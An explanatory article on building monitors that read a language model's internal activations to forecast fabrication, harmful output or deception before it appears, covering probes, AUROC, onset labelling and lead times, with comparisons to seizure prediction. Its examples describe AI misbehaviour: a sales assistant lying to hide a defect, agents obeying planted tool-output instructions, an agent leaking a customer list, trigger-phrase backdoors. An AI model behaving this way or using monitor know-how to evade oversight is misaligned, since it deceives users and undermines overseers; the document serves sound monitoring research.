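# Forecasting language model misbehaviour from internal states

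## Internal-state monitors and what counts as an early warning

An internal-state monitor is a small program that runs beside a large language model, reads some of the numbers the model computes while generating text, and raises an alarm when those numbers suggest that harmful, fabricated or deceptive output is coming. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built monitors for requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the monitors now running in public versions of Gemini, Google's main model.

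Their study covers only user prompts. A monitor can also follow the model's output as it is generated, and then its value depends largely on timing. If the alarm comes before the first harmful word, there is time to stop the model or make it start again, whereas a later alarm may still be useful but comes after the failure has begun.

### How activations become an alarm

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next.

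A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce next-token probabilities. It keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token, and every layer adds something to it. The model converts only the vector that leaves the last layer into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a monitor could read about 131,000 numbers for every token. In models of this kind, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so an activation contains nothing from words the model has yet to write. A monitor therefore has to base its forecast on what the model has computed about the words already there.

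A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property from activations, for example whether the text is about to turn harmful. The usual kind is linear:

s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in another chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with six numbers instead of thousands. The numbers describe a film review, such as how many positive and negative words it has. Their weighted total is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a score of 0.70 for "positive review".

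To train a probe, a developer runs the language model on many texts labelled as failing or healthy, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the failing texts score high and the healthy ones score low. On texts unlike those used in training, a score of 0.70 need not mean a 70% chance of failure.

Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model of similar ability check everything the first one handles could double the cost. A probe adds only a little arithmetic, because the monitored model already computes the activations.

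A monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) plot the score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero and climbs, and the monitor flags the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Their probe is more elaborate than a linear one, with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a running memory of earlier tokens, but the threshold works in the same way. Raising it leads to fewer false alarms, but also to later alarms and more missed failures.

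### Three tasks on one response

Suppose a user asks about a bridge in a small town, and the model answers in 19 tokens:

The (1) bridge (2) opened (3) in (4) 1932 (5) . (6) Its (7) designer (8) was (9) Harold (10) Finch (11) , (12) who (13) also (14) built (15) the (16) harbour (17) wall (18) . (19)

The year is right, but the designer, Harold Finch, never existed. This fabrication is the failure, and its onset is token 10, the first token that belongs to it.

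*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three tasks that a monitor might perform on a response like this. In response classification, the monitor labels the whole response once, after token 19, as containing a failure or not. That is enough for an operator who holds back every answer until it is complete. In failure detection, the monitor labels each token according to whether the failure is under way, and the correct label changes from no to yes at token 10. Early warning requires an alarm by token 9, before the invented name appears, when the operator can stop the model or steer it towards admitting that it does not know.

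Token 9 is the last point at which an alarm can arrive before the software picks "Harold". The computation that reads "was" also produces the probabilities for the next token, so the software has to wait for the monitor's result before picking. An alarm at token 2 leaves more time to act but is harder to interpret. The activations may already reflect that the model has no good answer to the question, or the alarm may have coincided with a bad response by chance.

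### Sensitivity, false alarms and AUROC

Take an invented test on 1,000 responses, of which 20 contain a failure. The monitor produces these counts:

| First alarm | 20 failing responses | 980 healthy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before the onset | 6 | no onset |
| At or after the onset | 10 | no onset |
| At any time | 16 | 49 |
| Never | 4 | 931 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the monitor catches. It is 80% (16 of 20) if any alarm counts, but 30% (6 of 20) if only early warnings count, so a report that presents the 80% as "prediction" misleads its readers. The monitor also raises false alarms on 5% of healthy responses (49 of 980). Because healthy responses are much more common than failures, they account for about three in four of the responses with an alarm (49 of 65).

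These counts depend on the threshold, and researchers often want a measure that does not. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen failing case, and S⁻ is the score of a randomly chosen healthy one. If two failing cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failing case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

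Nothing in the formula refers to time. To compute AUROC over whole responses, an evaluator has to reduce each response to one number, and a common choice is the highest score any of its tokens received. Three monitors could then treat the bridge answer as follows, with the threshold at 0.8:

| Monitor | Highest score | First alarm | Distance from the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | token 2 | 8 tokens before |
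| B | 0.9 | token 9 | 1 token before |
| C | 0.9 | token 18 | 8 tokens after |

If the highest score for each of the other responses in the test is also the same across the three monitors, their AUROCs are identical, even though monitor C never gives anyone a chance to prevent the fabrication.

De Negri and colleagues show with real probes that a very high AUROC is compatible with almost any alarm timing. As part of PREWARN, their protocol for scoring alarms against the onset, they took probes that detect repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of its token allowance. They altered the scores within each response but kept the highest one unchanged, and the AUROC stayed the same. When they shuffled the scores at random among the tokens, the first alarm came before the onset in 95 to 96% of the failing responses that had an alarm. When they removed every score except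 the highest, that share was 1 or 2%. Nobody could deploy the shuffled version, because it moves scores from the end of a response to its beginning.

AUROC also doesn't measure how a monitor performs at a particular alarm threshold, and a monitor needs a threshold to run. Gao tested a probe on an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) after it had read malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold set so that safe behaviour would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the test too small to support a firm conclusion, but it illustrates what a high AUROC can hide. If the top 5% of safe cases outscore every failing case, and the failing cases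 outscore all the other safe cases, the AUROC is still 0.95.

### The comparison with seizure prediction

Epilepsy researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. According to Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, in *Seizure prediction*, almost 1% of people have epilepsy, and drugs fail to control the seizures in about 30% of them. Much of the burden comes from not knowing when the next seizure will happen. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. A prediction algorithm computes features from the continuous recording, and a decision rule turns them into alarms. This approach assumes that there is a pre-seizure or "preictal" state, distinct from the seizure itself, the recovery afterwards and the ordinary stretches between seizures. Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023), in *Seizure forecasting*,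 acknowledge that three decades of progress have not produced a definition of this state. Its length is also unsettled. In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, the horizon that gave the best forecasts varied from about 7 to 20 minutes between patients.

Seizures are also rare in continuous recordings. Kuhlmann and colleagues describe a competition dataset with 1,139 seizures in 1,326 days of recording, from three people whose seizures were hard to predict. A typical seizure lasts between 30 seconds and two minutes, according to *Multi-perspective characterization of seizure prediction based on microstate analysis*. Even at two minutes each, the seizures would fill little more than a thousandth of the recording, and an algorithm could raise false alarms at any time in the rest. False alarms can increase anxiety and reduce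 trust in the device, as Alasade, Gehani and colleagues (2026) note in *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*. A missed seizure can mean an injury that a warning would have prevented. With notice, a patient could take extra medication, alert a carer or stay off the road, according to *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting*.

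The history of seizure prediction is the main reason to borrow from the field. Around the turn of the century, many algorithms appeared to predict seizures, and optimism was high. Then a 2007 review found that the literature allowed "no definite conclusion" on whether seizures were predictable. Kuhlmann and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to flawed methods, and report that stricter tests found no prediction better than chance. One trap is that lengthening the period in which a seizure may follow an alarm makes the alarm look correct more often, even if it carries no information. A later trial of an implanted warning device did predict seizures better than chance in nine people, but this required far longer recordings and a real-time test.

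Monitors of language models invite the same mistakes, because they also track internal signals for a rare event with a definite beginning, and false alarms and missed events both do harm. Researchers in both fields have confused detection with prediction. Alasade and colleagues searched for studies of seizure prediction, read 94 papers in full and rejected 77. The most common reason, which applied to 21 papers, was that they only detected or classified seizures. Seizure researchers have also defined terms that apply directly to language models, including the minimum lead (the shortest warning that is still useful) and the occurrence period (the span in which the event must then begin).

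The comparison with the brain has limits, most of which favour the language model. A model produces text in tokens, so lead time is measured first in tokens, and eight tokens may take well under a second. But an operator can hold back the next token while a slower, more careful check runs, which is impossible with a brain, so a warning one token ahead may be enough. Pausing helps less with an agent, because it can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

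An operator can also restore exactly the same text and let the model continue from it again, whereas a neurologist can observe each pre-seizure hour only once. Gao ran ten continuations for each case. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the continuations can differ, and the share that fail directly estimates the risk at that point in the text.

An EEG has one advantage over a model's activations: it picks up activity that nobody watching the patient could see. Activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, as long as its weights do not change. Gao concludes that they contain no information about the coming failure beyond what is in that text, at least for a reader with unlimited skill and computing power. Real monitors have limited skill and computing power, so a probe can still predict failure better than a practical reader of the same text, but each experiment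 has to test whether it does.

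## What an internal state can reveal about text not yet written

In the bridge example, the model invents a designer called Harold Finch, whose name first appears at token 10. A monitor that raises a well-founded alarm by token 9 must be detecting something that makes the invention likely. That could be the prompt itself, which is about an obscure bridge that the model has little information about. The model may also have represented the name, or at least the fact that it will give one, before writing it. Or the text so far may be leading towards the error, since an answer that reads "Its designer was" is hard to continue without a name.

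### Evidence from the prompt and from drift

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a linear probe to forecast the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B before the model had written anything. The probe's input was one activation, taken at layer 18 of 32 for the last token of the prompt. In one test, the model wrote out some reasoning about a question and then either answered it or declined because the question had no answer. The probe made a forecast only when its score was above a threshold that had given at least 90% correct forecasts on separate data. It made forecasts for about 44% of the questions in one dataset and 15% in another, and more than 90% of those forecasts were right.

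The same probes did worse on longer outputs and failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May's explanation is that a model without the relevant knowledge has no internal signal that its answer is wrong.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), two models generated lists of random samples, and their activations predicted nearby tokens much better than distant ones. Prediction improved as the context filled with more of the model's own output. The share of variance explained rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and close to 1 for a Qwen model. What a model has already written narrows what it can write next, so a monitor's task gets easier as the response goes on, but there is less time left to act.

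### Content represented before the model writes it

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to recover later tokens from a single activation of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and they tested whether the activation at "in" already encodes "York". They inserted the activation into an unrelated context, which they had trained to bring out whatever the activation encodes, and let the model continue. At the best layer, this recovered the later token in about 48% of cases, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. Accuracy was 26% where the model's confidence in its next token was low and 95% where that confidence was close to 100%. The test used only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

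In ordinary text, this look-ahead is short. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes on three larger models to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better at any layer than guessing from word frequencies. An activation eight tokens before "Harold" is therefore unlikely to contain the name, but it could still contain broader information about the response.

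Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested such broader properties. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on activations from the end of the prompt in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The targets included the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and whether an answer would be correct. The probes beat chance on every target, including correctness, which Ashok and May's probes could not predict. In two tasks, they also applied the probes at points during the response. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end.

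Dong and colleagues call this planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, disagree, because predicting a model's output doesn't show that the model has a plan. If a model always counts upwards in even numbers, a probe could predict its output far ahead, though the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen ask for causal evidence that an activation leads the model to write both the later word and preceding text that fits it.

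They then repeated the animal experiment. A probe on Llama-3-8B again did well, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and wrong guesses, and has a maximum of 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. They took the activations at the end of one prompt and replaced them, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other one. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the original animal usually stayed. The probe may have based its forecast on the story's setting, which came from the prompt and was still available to the model in the earlier tokens when it generated the animal.

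Rhyming verse provides better evidence, because the end of a line constrains the words before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small production model from Anthropic. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model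 may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan.

Open models do this less reliably. Ma and Rui could predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens ahead on average. The largest model in each of three model families showed this clearly. They then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in 63% of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect. These two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so the probe read information at the line break that the models did not use.

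Hanna and Ameisen found planning over very short distances. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" helped the model choose "an" instead of "a" just before that word. When they steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the rhyme changed in about 40% of couplets, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters.

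A monitor can use any signal that reliably comes before a failure, whether or not the signal reflects a plan or affects the output. But a signal that doesn't help cause the failure may stop predicting it on a new kind of prompt, and suppressing the signal would not prevent the failure. The causal evidence for planning comes from rhymes and grammar, where a later word imposes a strict requirement on the text. It doesn't establish that models represent fabricated names or harmful instructions many tokens in advance.

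### What an ideal reader could know

A model computes any representation of its future output from text that somebody else could also read. Gao's conclusion that activations add no information beyond that text follows from a short argument. Let O be everything the model has read, including its own output so far, let A be the activation, and let Y indicate whether a failure follows.

1. With the weights θ fixed, the activation is a function of the text: A = f_θ(O).
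2. For someone who already knows O, learning A therefore removes no further uncertainty about Y. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0.
3. Any monitor h(A) is also a rule about the text, h(f_θ(O)). A reader with the text and the weights could run the model, obtain the activation and apply the same probe.

The best possible forecast from the text is therefore at least as good as the best possible one from the activations, provided O is complete. If a reviewer sees the conversation but not the operator's hidden instructions or a document the model retrieved, the activations can reveal something the reviewer could not have worked out.

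The advantage of a probe is that, with only a few thousand weights, it can pick out a result that a reader would otherwise have to work out from scratch.

A probe can predict a lie without revealing a hidden intent to lie. Suppose a probe predicts, before the first token, that a model acting as a sales assistant will lie to a customer. If the operator's instructions told the model to hide a defect, anyone who read them could have made the same forecast. Gao therefore treats a successful probe as evidence that information is accessible, but says that it does not establish hidden intent. To show that an internal state drives the lie, researchers would need to change that state and see whether the lie goes away, as they did with rhymes.

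But real readers, unlike the ideal one, don't know a model's billions of weights and can't carry out its entire computation. For example, developers could train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain harmless-looking phrase. The ideal reader would discover this from the weights, while a person reading the conversation would see only a harmless phrase.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) measured how large the gap can be. Forecasters saw a question and one complete run of the model's reasoning and final answer, then estimated how likely the model was to reach the same answer if run again. One forecaster was a copy of the model under study, trained on the forecasting task. For Qwen3.5-2B, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true rates, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5.4 and Claude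 Opus 4.6, given the same text, reached 0.22 and 0.27, at more than 10,000 times the estimated computing cost.

The trained forecaster received only text, so the text contained the information, as the argument requires, and the two larger models failed to extract it. But the forecaster's advantage shrank on unfamiliar data. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the researchers held out one type of question from training. The correlation on that type was 0.31, against 0.22 for GPT-5.4. When they held out a whole dataset, the correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.24 until they trained the forecaster further on the new data.

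Their forecaster also takes much more training than a probe, because they trained all of OLMo's weights along with a small network on top. Its correlation was 0.57, which fell to 0.48 when they froze OLMo's weights and trained only the small network. Still, *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that simple probes can beat practical text-based methods at predicting harmful responses.

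### The limit set by random sampling

Neither a probe nor an ideal reader can determine which tokens the software will later pick at random. Suppose an operator runs 100 continuations from one state and 30 of them fail. A monitor receives the same activations each time, so it must give the same forecast. "No failure" is right in 70 cases and "failure" in 30, so no yes-or-no forecast for that state can be right more than 70% of the time. If q is the probability of failure from a given state, the maximum accuracy for that state is the larger of q and 1 − q.

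The best forecast for that state is the probability, 30%. In an invented set of 1,000 responses, 900 have a 1% risk of failure and the other 100 have a 30% risk, which gives 39 expected failures. A perfect monitor assigns every response its true risk and raises an alarm for the 100 risky ones. It catches 30 of the 39 failures, and 70 of its 100 alarms are false. Its AUROC is 0.85, and no other monitor could do better from the same states. If accuracy were the only goal, the monitor should never raise an alarm, because every response is more likely to be healthy than not. Whether catching 30 failures justifies 70 false alarms depends on how much harm a missed failure and a false alarm each do.

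Chance also makes early forecasts less certain than late ones. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers about the bridge stop after the year it opened. The other 40 continue with "Its designer was", and of these, 30 give an invented name and 10 state that the designer was never recorded. At the end of the prompt, the best yes-or-no forecast is that the answer will not contain an invented name, which is right 70 times in 100. A monitor that waits to see whether the answer continues can predict no failure for the 60 short answers and failure for the other 40, which makes it right 90 times but leaves almost no time before the name is written.

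The limit disappears if the software always picks the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, because each state then has only one continuation. Dong and colleagues took their labels from responses produced by greedy decoding and left random sampling for later work, so their results don't show how well a probe would predict what a user receives when the software samples at random.

### Running many continuations from one state

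Developers can estimate q for a state by restarting the model many times from the saved text and counting the continuations that fail. For an agent, they must also restore the files, accounts and web pages it was using, which is practical mainly in a simulated environment.

When a seizure-prediction algorithm raises an alarm and no seizure follows, epilepsy researchers can't tell whether the algorithm was wrong or the risk was high and the patient was lucky. With a language model, developers can check by generating many new continuations from the point where the alarm was raised. If 40 of 100 continuations fail, the alarm was justified even though the original response was harmless.

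The estimate needs enough runs to be useful. If 30 of 100 continuations fail, the true probability of failure is probably between about 22% and 40% (a 95% confidence interval). If 3 of 10 fail, the range is about 11% to 60%. Rare failures are even harder to measure, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains for models that reproduce their training text. If each run fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in M runs is (1 − q)^M. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 continuations, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and one observed failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

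The result also applies only to the settings used, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that the temperature and other settings for a set of stored runs are lost, so nobody can add comparable runs.

Continuing every response many times takes too much compute, but developers can do it to label training data. Levy and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and trained their forecaster on how often the answers agreed. Once trained, the forecaster needed only one run per prompt. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) applies the same idea to activations. The model's internal states cluster together when they are likely to lead it to express the same meaning, so a probe can estimate the probability of that meaning without extra sampling.

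## Marking when a failure begins and choosing how far ahead to warn

The failure in the bridge answer is one invented name, and everything before it is true, so it is clear where the failure begins. Many failures begin less clearly, and an evaluator has to decide where each one starts before calling any alarm early or late. The evaluator then has to decide how much notice an alarm must give to be useful.

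### Where each kind of failure begins

Fabricated statements are the simplest case. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines the onset as the first token that a human annotator marked as hallucinated. The marked spans averaged about 11 tokens, so an alarm raised 11 tokens after the onset will often come after the false claim is complete.

Harmful text is harder to mark to the exact token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply that starts "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers handled this when labelling a safety classifier's training data. They cut each unsafe response after every token and had several models continue from each cut. A cut passed the first test if at least 85% of the completed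 responses were unsafe or controversial. Used alone, this test would mark the point where harm becomes likely, which can come well before any harm appears. Another model therefore read only the text up to the cut and judged whether it was already unsafe. The developers marked the onset at the first token that passed both tests.

Human annotators tend to disagree about individual tokens, so for their timing test the same developers asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence, and dropped responses with inconsistent annotations. Kavumba and colleagues timed alarms on 813 of the remaining responses. Because an unsafe sentence usually opens with neutral words, they counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. An alarm halfway through a harmful instruction therefore passes. In 91% of the responses the marked sentence was the first one, so on this test an early warning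 would nearly always have to be based on the prompt or the first few words of the response.

For an agent, a failure begins with an action, and *DreamGuard* (2026) uses the earliest proposed action that would cause a concrete hazard if executed. An action that only looks sensitive does not count. If the record doesn't clearly show where the failure begins, the researchers include the case in overall scores but leave it out of the timing results.

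Marking only the onset may not be enough for an agent, though. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) records three steps: the first at which the risk is visible, the one that violates the policy, and the last at which intervening still prevents the harm. Suppose an office agent reads a message at step 4 from a stranger asking for the customer list. At step 6 it copies the list to a folder that outsiders can open, which company policy forbids, and at step 8 it sends the stranger the link. The onset is step 6, so an alarm at step 5 is an early warning and an alarm at step 7 is a detection, but both come in time to keep the list from the stranger. An evaluator who records only the onset would not know that the second alarm was still useful.

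Deception is the hardest case, because the intent, the plan and the false statement can come at different times. Take the sales assistant whose prompt instructs it to hide a defect. Suppose the model writes in its reasoning, at token 40, that it will not mention the cracked frame, and tells the customer at token 120 that the frame is sound. An alarm at token 60 would come 60 tokens before the lie but 20 tokens after the plan, and the intent arguably began with the prompt.

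*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a model's intent is a poor marker of when deception begins. To call a statement strategic deception, an evaluator has to reason about what the model would have done in other situations, which is even harder if the model is playing a deceptive character. The paper discusses one workaround, which is to look for statements the model believes to be untrue. This still requires evidence of what the model believes, but the evaluator can mark the onset at the statement's position in the text.

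Some probes are trained on intent instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained a probe to classify whether a model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. It left out the last five tokens of each response, so the probe's input included "The blue whale is the" but not the "largest" or "smallest" that came next. A high score at that point comes before the false word but after the instruction to be dishonest.

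For agents, *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) marks onset at the first step where the agent's behaviour reveals whether it will be honest. If a file is missing, this could be the step where the agent fabricates a replacement, even if it misleads the user only several steps later. The paper then uses activations only from earlier steps. Its lead times are therefore shorter than if they were measured to the message the user reads. Comparing two deception monitors requires the same definition of onset for both.

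### How a late label turns a detection into a warning

Suppose a monitor raises its first alarm on the bridge answer at token 12, the comma after "Harold Finch". The reader has already seen the invented name. Whether the alarm counts as a warning depends on the annotator:

| Where the annotator puts the onset | Reason | Result for an alarm at token 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 7, "Its" | Start of the sentence | Detection, 5 tokens late |
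| Token 10, "Harold" | First token of the fabrication | Detection, 2 tokens late |
| Token 15, "built" | First claim the annotator looked up | Early warning, 3 tokens ahead |
| Token 19, the full stop | End of the sentence | Early warning, 7 tokens ahead |

The monitor is the same in every row. If an annotator tends to mark onsets late, a monitor that only recognises invented names after they appear will seem to predict them. De Negri and colleagues had this problem when the model they used as a judge placed some onsets hundreds of tokens late. Marking onsets too early makes real warnings look like detections. An alarm at token 9 is a real warning, but it counts as a detection if the onset is marked at token 7.

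De Negri and colleagues cite a well-known example from medicine, a hospital warning system called the Epic Sepsis Model. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The system seems to have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

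The evaluator should therefore fix the onset rule before seeing any alarms, and the annotators shouldn't see the monitor's scores. When the onset is disputed, it is safer to record the earliest and latest defensible onsets and count an alarm as early only if it comes before the earliest. In the bridge answer, the alarm at token 9 would then not count as early if someone placed the onset at the start of the sentence. Losing that alarm is acceptable when the evaluation is meant to show that a monitor can predict failures.

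### The minimum lead and the occurrence period

A warning that comes before the onset can still be too late to use, or too early to indicate much about when the failure will happen. Seizure researchers handle this with two intervals. *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) requires a minimum lead, which is the time between the alarm and the earliest moment the seizure may begin. The seizure must then begin within the second interval, the occurrence period, which starts when the minimum lead ends.

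For tokens, let a be the token at which the alarm is raised, o the onset, L the minimum lead and P the length of the occurrence period. The alarm is correct if

L ≤ o − a < L + P

With L = 3 and P = 6, an alarm on the bridge answer is correct if it comes three to eight tokens before "Harold", at tokens 2 to 7. An alarm at token 9 is too late because it gives only one token of notice. *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) would count this as both a missed failure, because the failure began outside any occurrence period, and a false alarm, because no failure began inside the alarm's own period.

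The intervention determines both intervals. Winterhalder and colleagues estimate that an implanted device might need only a few seconds to control a seizure, while a patient needs at least tens of seconds to get out of danger. Drugs take longer, because they have to pass from the blood into the brain. The occurrence period cannot be too long, because a drug or an electrical stimulus has to remain effective throughout it, and a patient who has been warned spends all of it expecting a seizure.

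Lopes, Leal and colleagues (2023), in *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance*, used the two intervals to label their training data. They chose a minimum lead of 10 minutes, enough for a patient to take a fast-acting drug, and an occurrence period of 30 minutes. Recordings made between 40 and 10 minutes before a seizure were positive examples, and earlier recordings were negative. They discarded the last 10 minutes because an alarm then would come too late. A developer can label tokens in the same way, so that a probe's score does not depend on signs that appear only when it is too late to act.

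The term "prediction horizon" has two meanings in seizure prediction. Winterhalder and colleagues call the minimum lead the "seizure prediction horizon". A later paper from the same Freiburg group, *Seizure prediction: The impact of long prediction horizons* (Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2007), renames the minimum lead the "intervention time" and uses "prediction horizon" for the minimum lead and the occurrence period together. A "30-minute horizon" can therefore mean at least 30 minutes of notice or a seizure at some point in the next 30 minutes.

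*Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting* uses "horizon" in a third sense, distinct from minimum lead and occurrence period. The researchers extrapolated EEG features into the future and gave the extrapolated values to a seizure classifier, and the horizon is how far ahead they extrapolated. Each warning then stayed on for 30 minutes. A longer horizon gives more notice, but the extrapolated values become less accurate. Of the nine horizons they tried, from 10 seconds to 30 minutes, the best were the roughly 7 to 20 minutes mentioned earlier, and the best one was fairly stable for each patient. That range is rough because there were only five patients, but the results suggest that a developer should choose the horizon separately for each language model and type of failure, using data kept apart from the test.

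### Why long periods make success easy

A longer occurrence period gives every alarm more time to come true. Winterhalder and colleagues calculate that with a period of 50 minutes, alarms raised at random about once an hour would "predict" 57% of seizures, and alarms at regular intervals 83%.

They also tested a published prediction method on recordings from 21 patients, allowing at most 0.15 false alarms per hour. With occurrence periods of a few minutes, it predicted 10 to 20% of the seizures. As the period increased to 36 minutes, sensitivity grew faster than chance would explain. With longer periods, it levelled off at about 50%, and the small further gains were no larger than those of random alarms. Lengthening the period is therefore justified only while it increases the monitor's sensitivity more than a random predictor's.

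Schelter and colleagues measured the burden that long occurrence periods place on patients. For one patient, with a minimum lead of 2 minutes and an occurrence period of 2 hours, their method predicted almost 80% of seizures. Half of its alarms were false, and the patient would have spent 15% of the time waiting for seizures that never came. Halving the occurrence period halved this false warning time but reduced sensitivity by 30%.

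Their arithmetic also shows why the two intervals need to stay separate. Two false alarms a day, each with an occurrence period of 2 hours, leave a patient waiting 4 hours, or 17% of the day, for seizures that don't come. If the researchers merge a minimum lead of 4 hours into the occurrence period, each false alarm accounts for 6 hours and the total rises to 12 hours, or 50% of the day. But merging makes sensitivity look better, because a seizure that begins a minute after the alarm now counts as predicted.

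If the occurrence period runs to the end of the response, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first token of every response has a sensitivity of almost 100%, missing only failures that begin immediately. A more selective monitor may still be useful under this rule, but its task is closer to deciding which prompts are risky. That is fine if the intervention covers the entire response, for example by sending the prompt to a more cautious model. But if the intervention is a demanding check on every token while the warning lasts, a false alarm with a period of 400 tokens requires eight times as many checks as one with a period of 50.

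### Four interventions at 50 tokens a second

A model that keeps writing at r tokens a second adds about r × T tokens during an intervention that takes T seconds. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. The times below for the second model and the human reviewer are assumptions, and real times vary widely.

| Intervention | Time needed | Minimum lead if the model keeps writing | Minimum lead if it pauses |
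|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the response | Under 0.02 s | 1 token | 1 token |
| Go back three tokens and resample | 0.06 s to rewrite them | 4 tokens | 4 tokens |
| Have a second model read the text | 2 s | About 100 tokens | 1 token |
| Ask a human reviewer | 60 s | About 3,000 tokens | 1 token |

Stopping generation needs the least warning, as long as the monitor's score is ready before the software picks the next token. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), running the probes took about 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, well under the 20 milliseconds available.

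For resampling, the minimum lead depends on where the model has to restart. In the earlier example of 100 answers about the bridge, 30 of the 40 that reached "Its designer was" went on to invent a name, so restarting after those words would fail again 75% of the time. Restarting after the first sentence would fail only 30% of the time, because many answers stop there, but restarting there means deleting tokens 7 to 9. If the reader must never see text disappear, the alarm has to come by token 6, four tokens before the name, when the failure is less certain.

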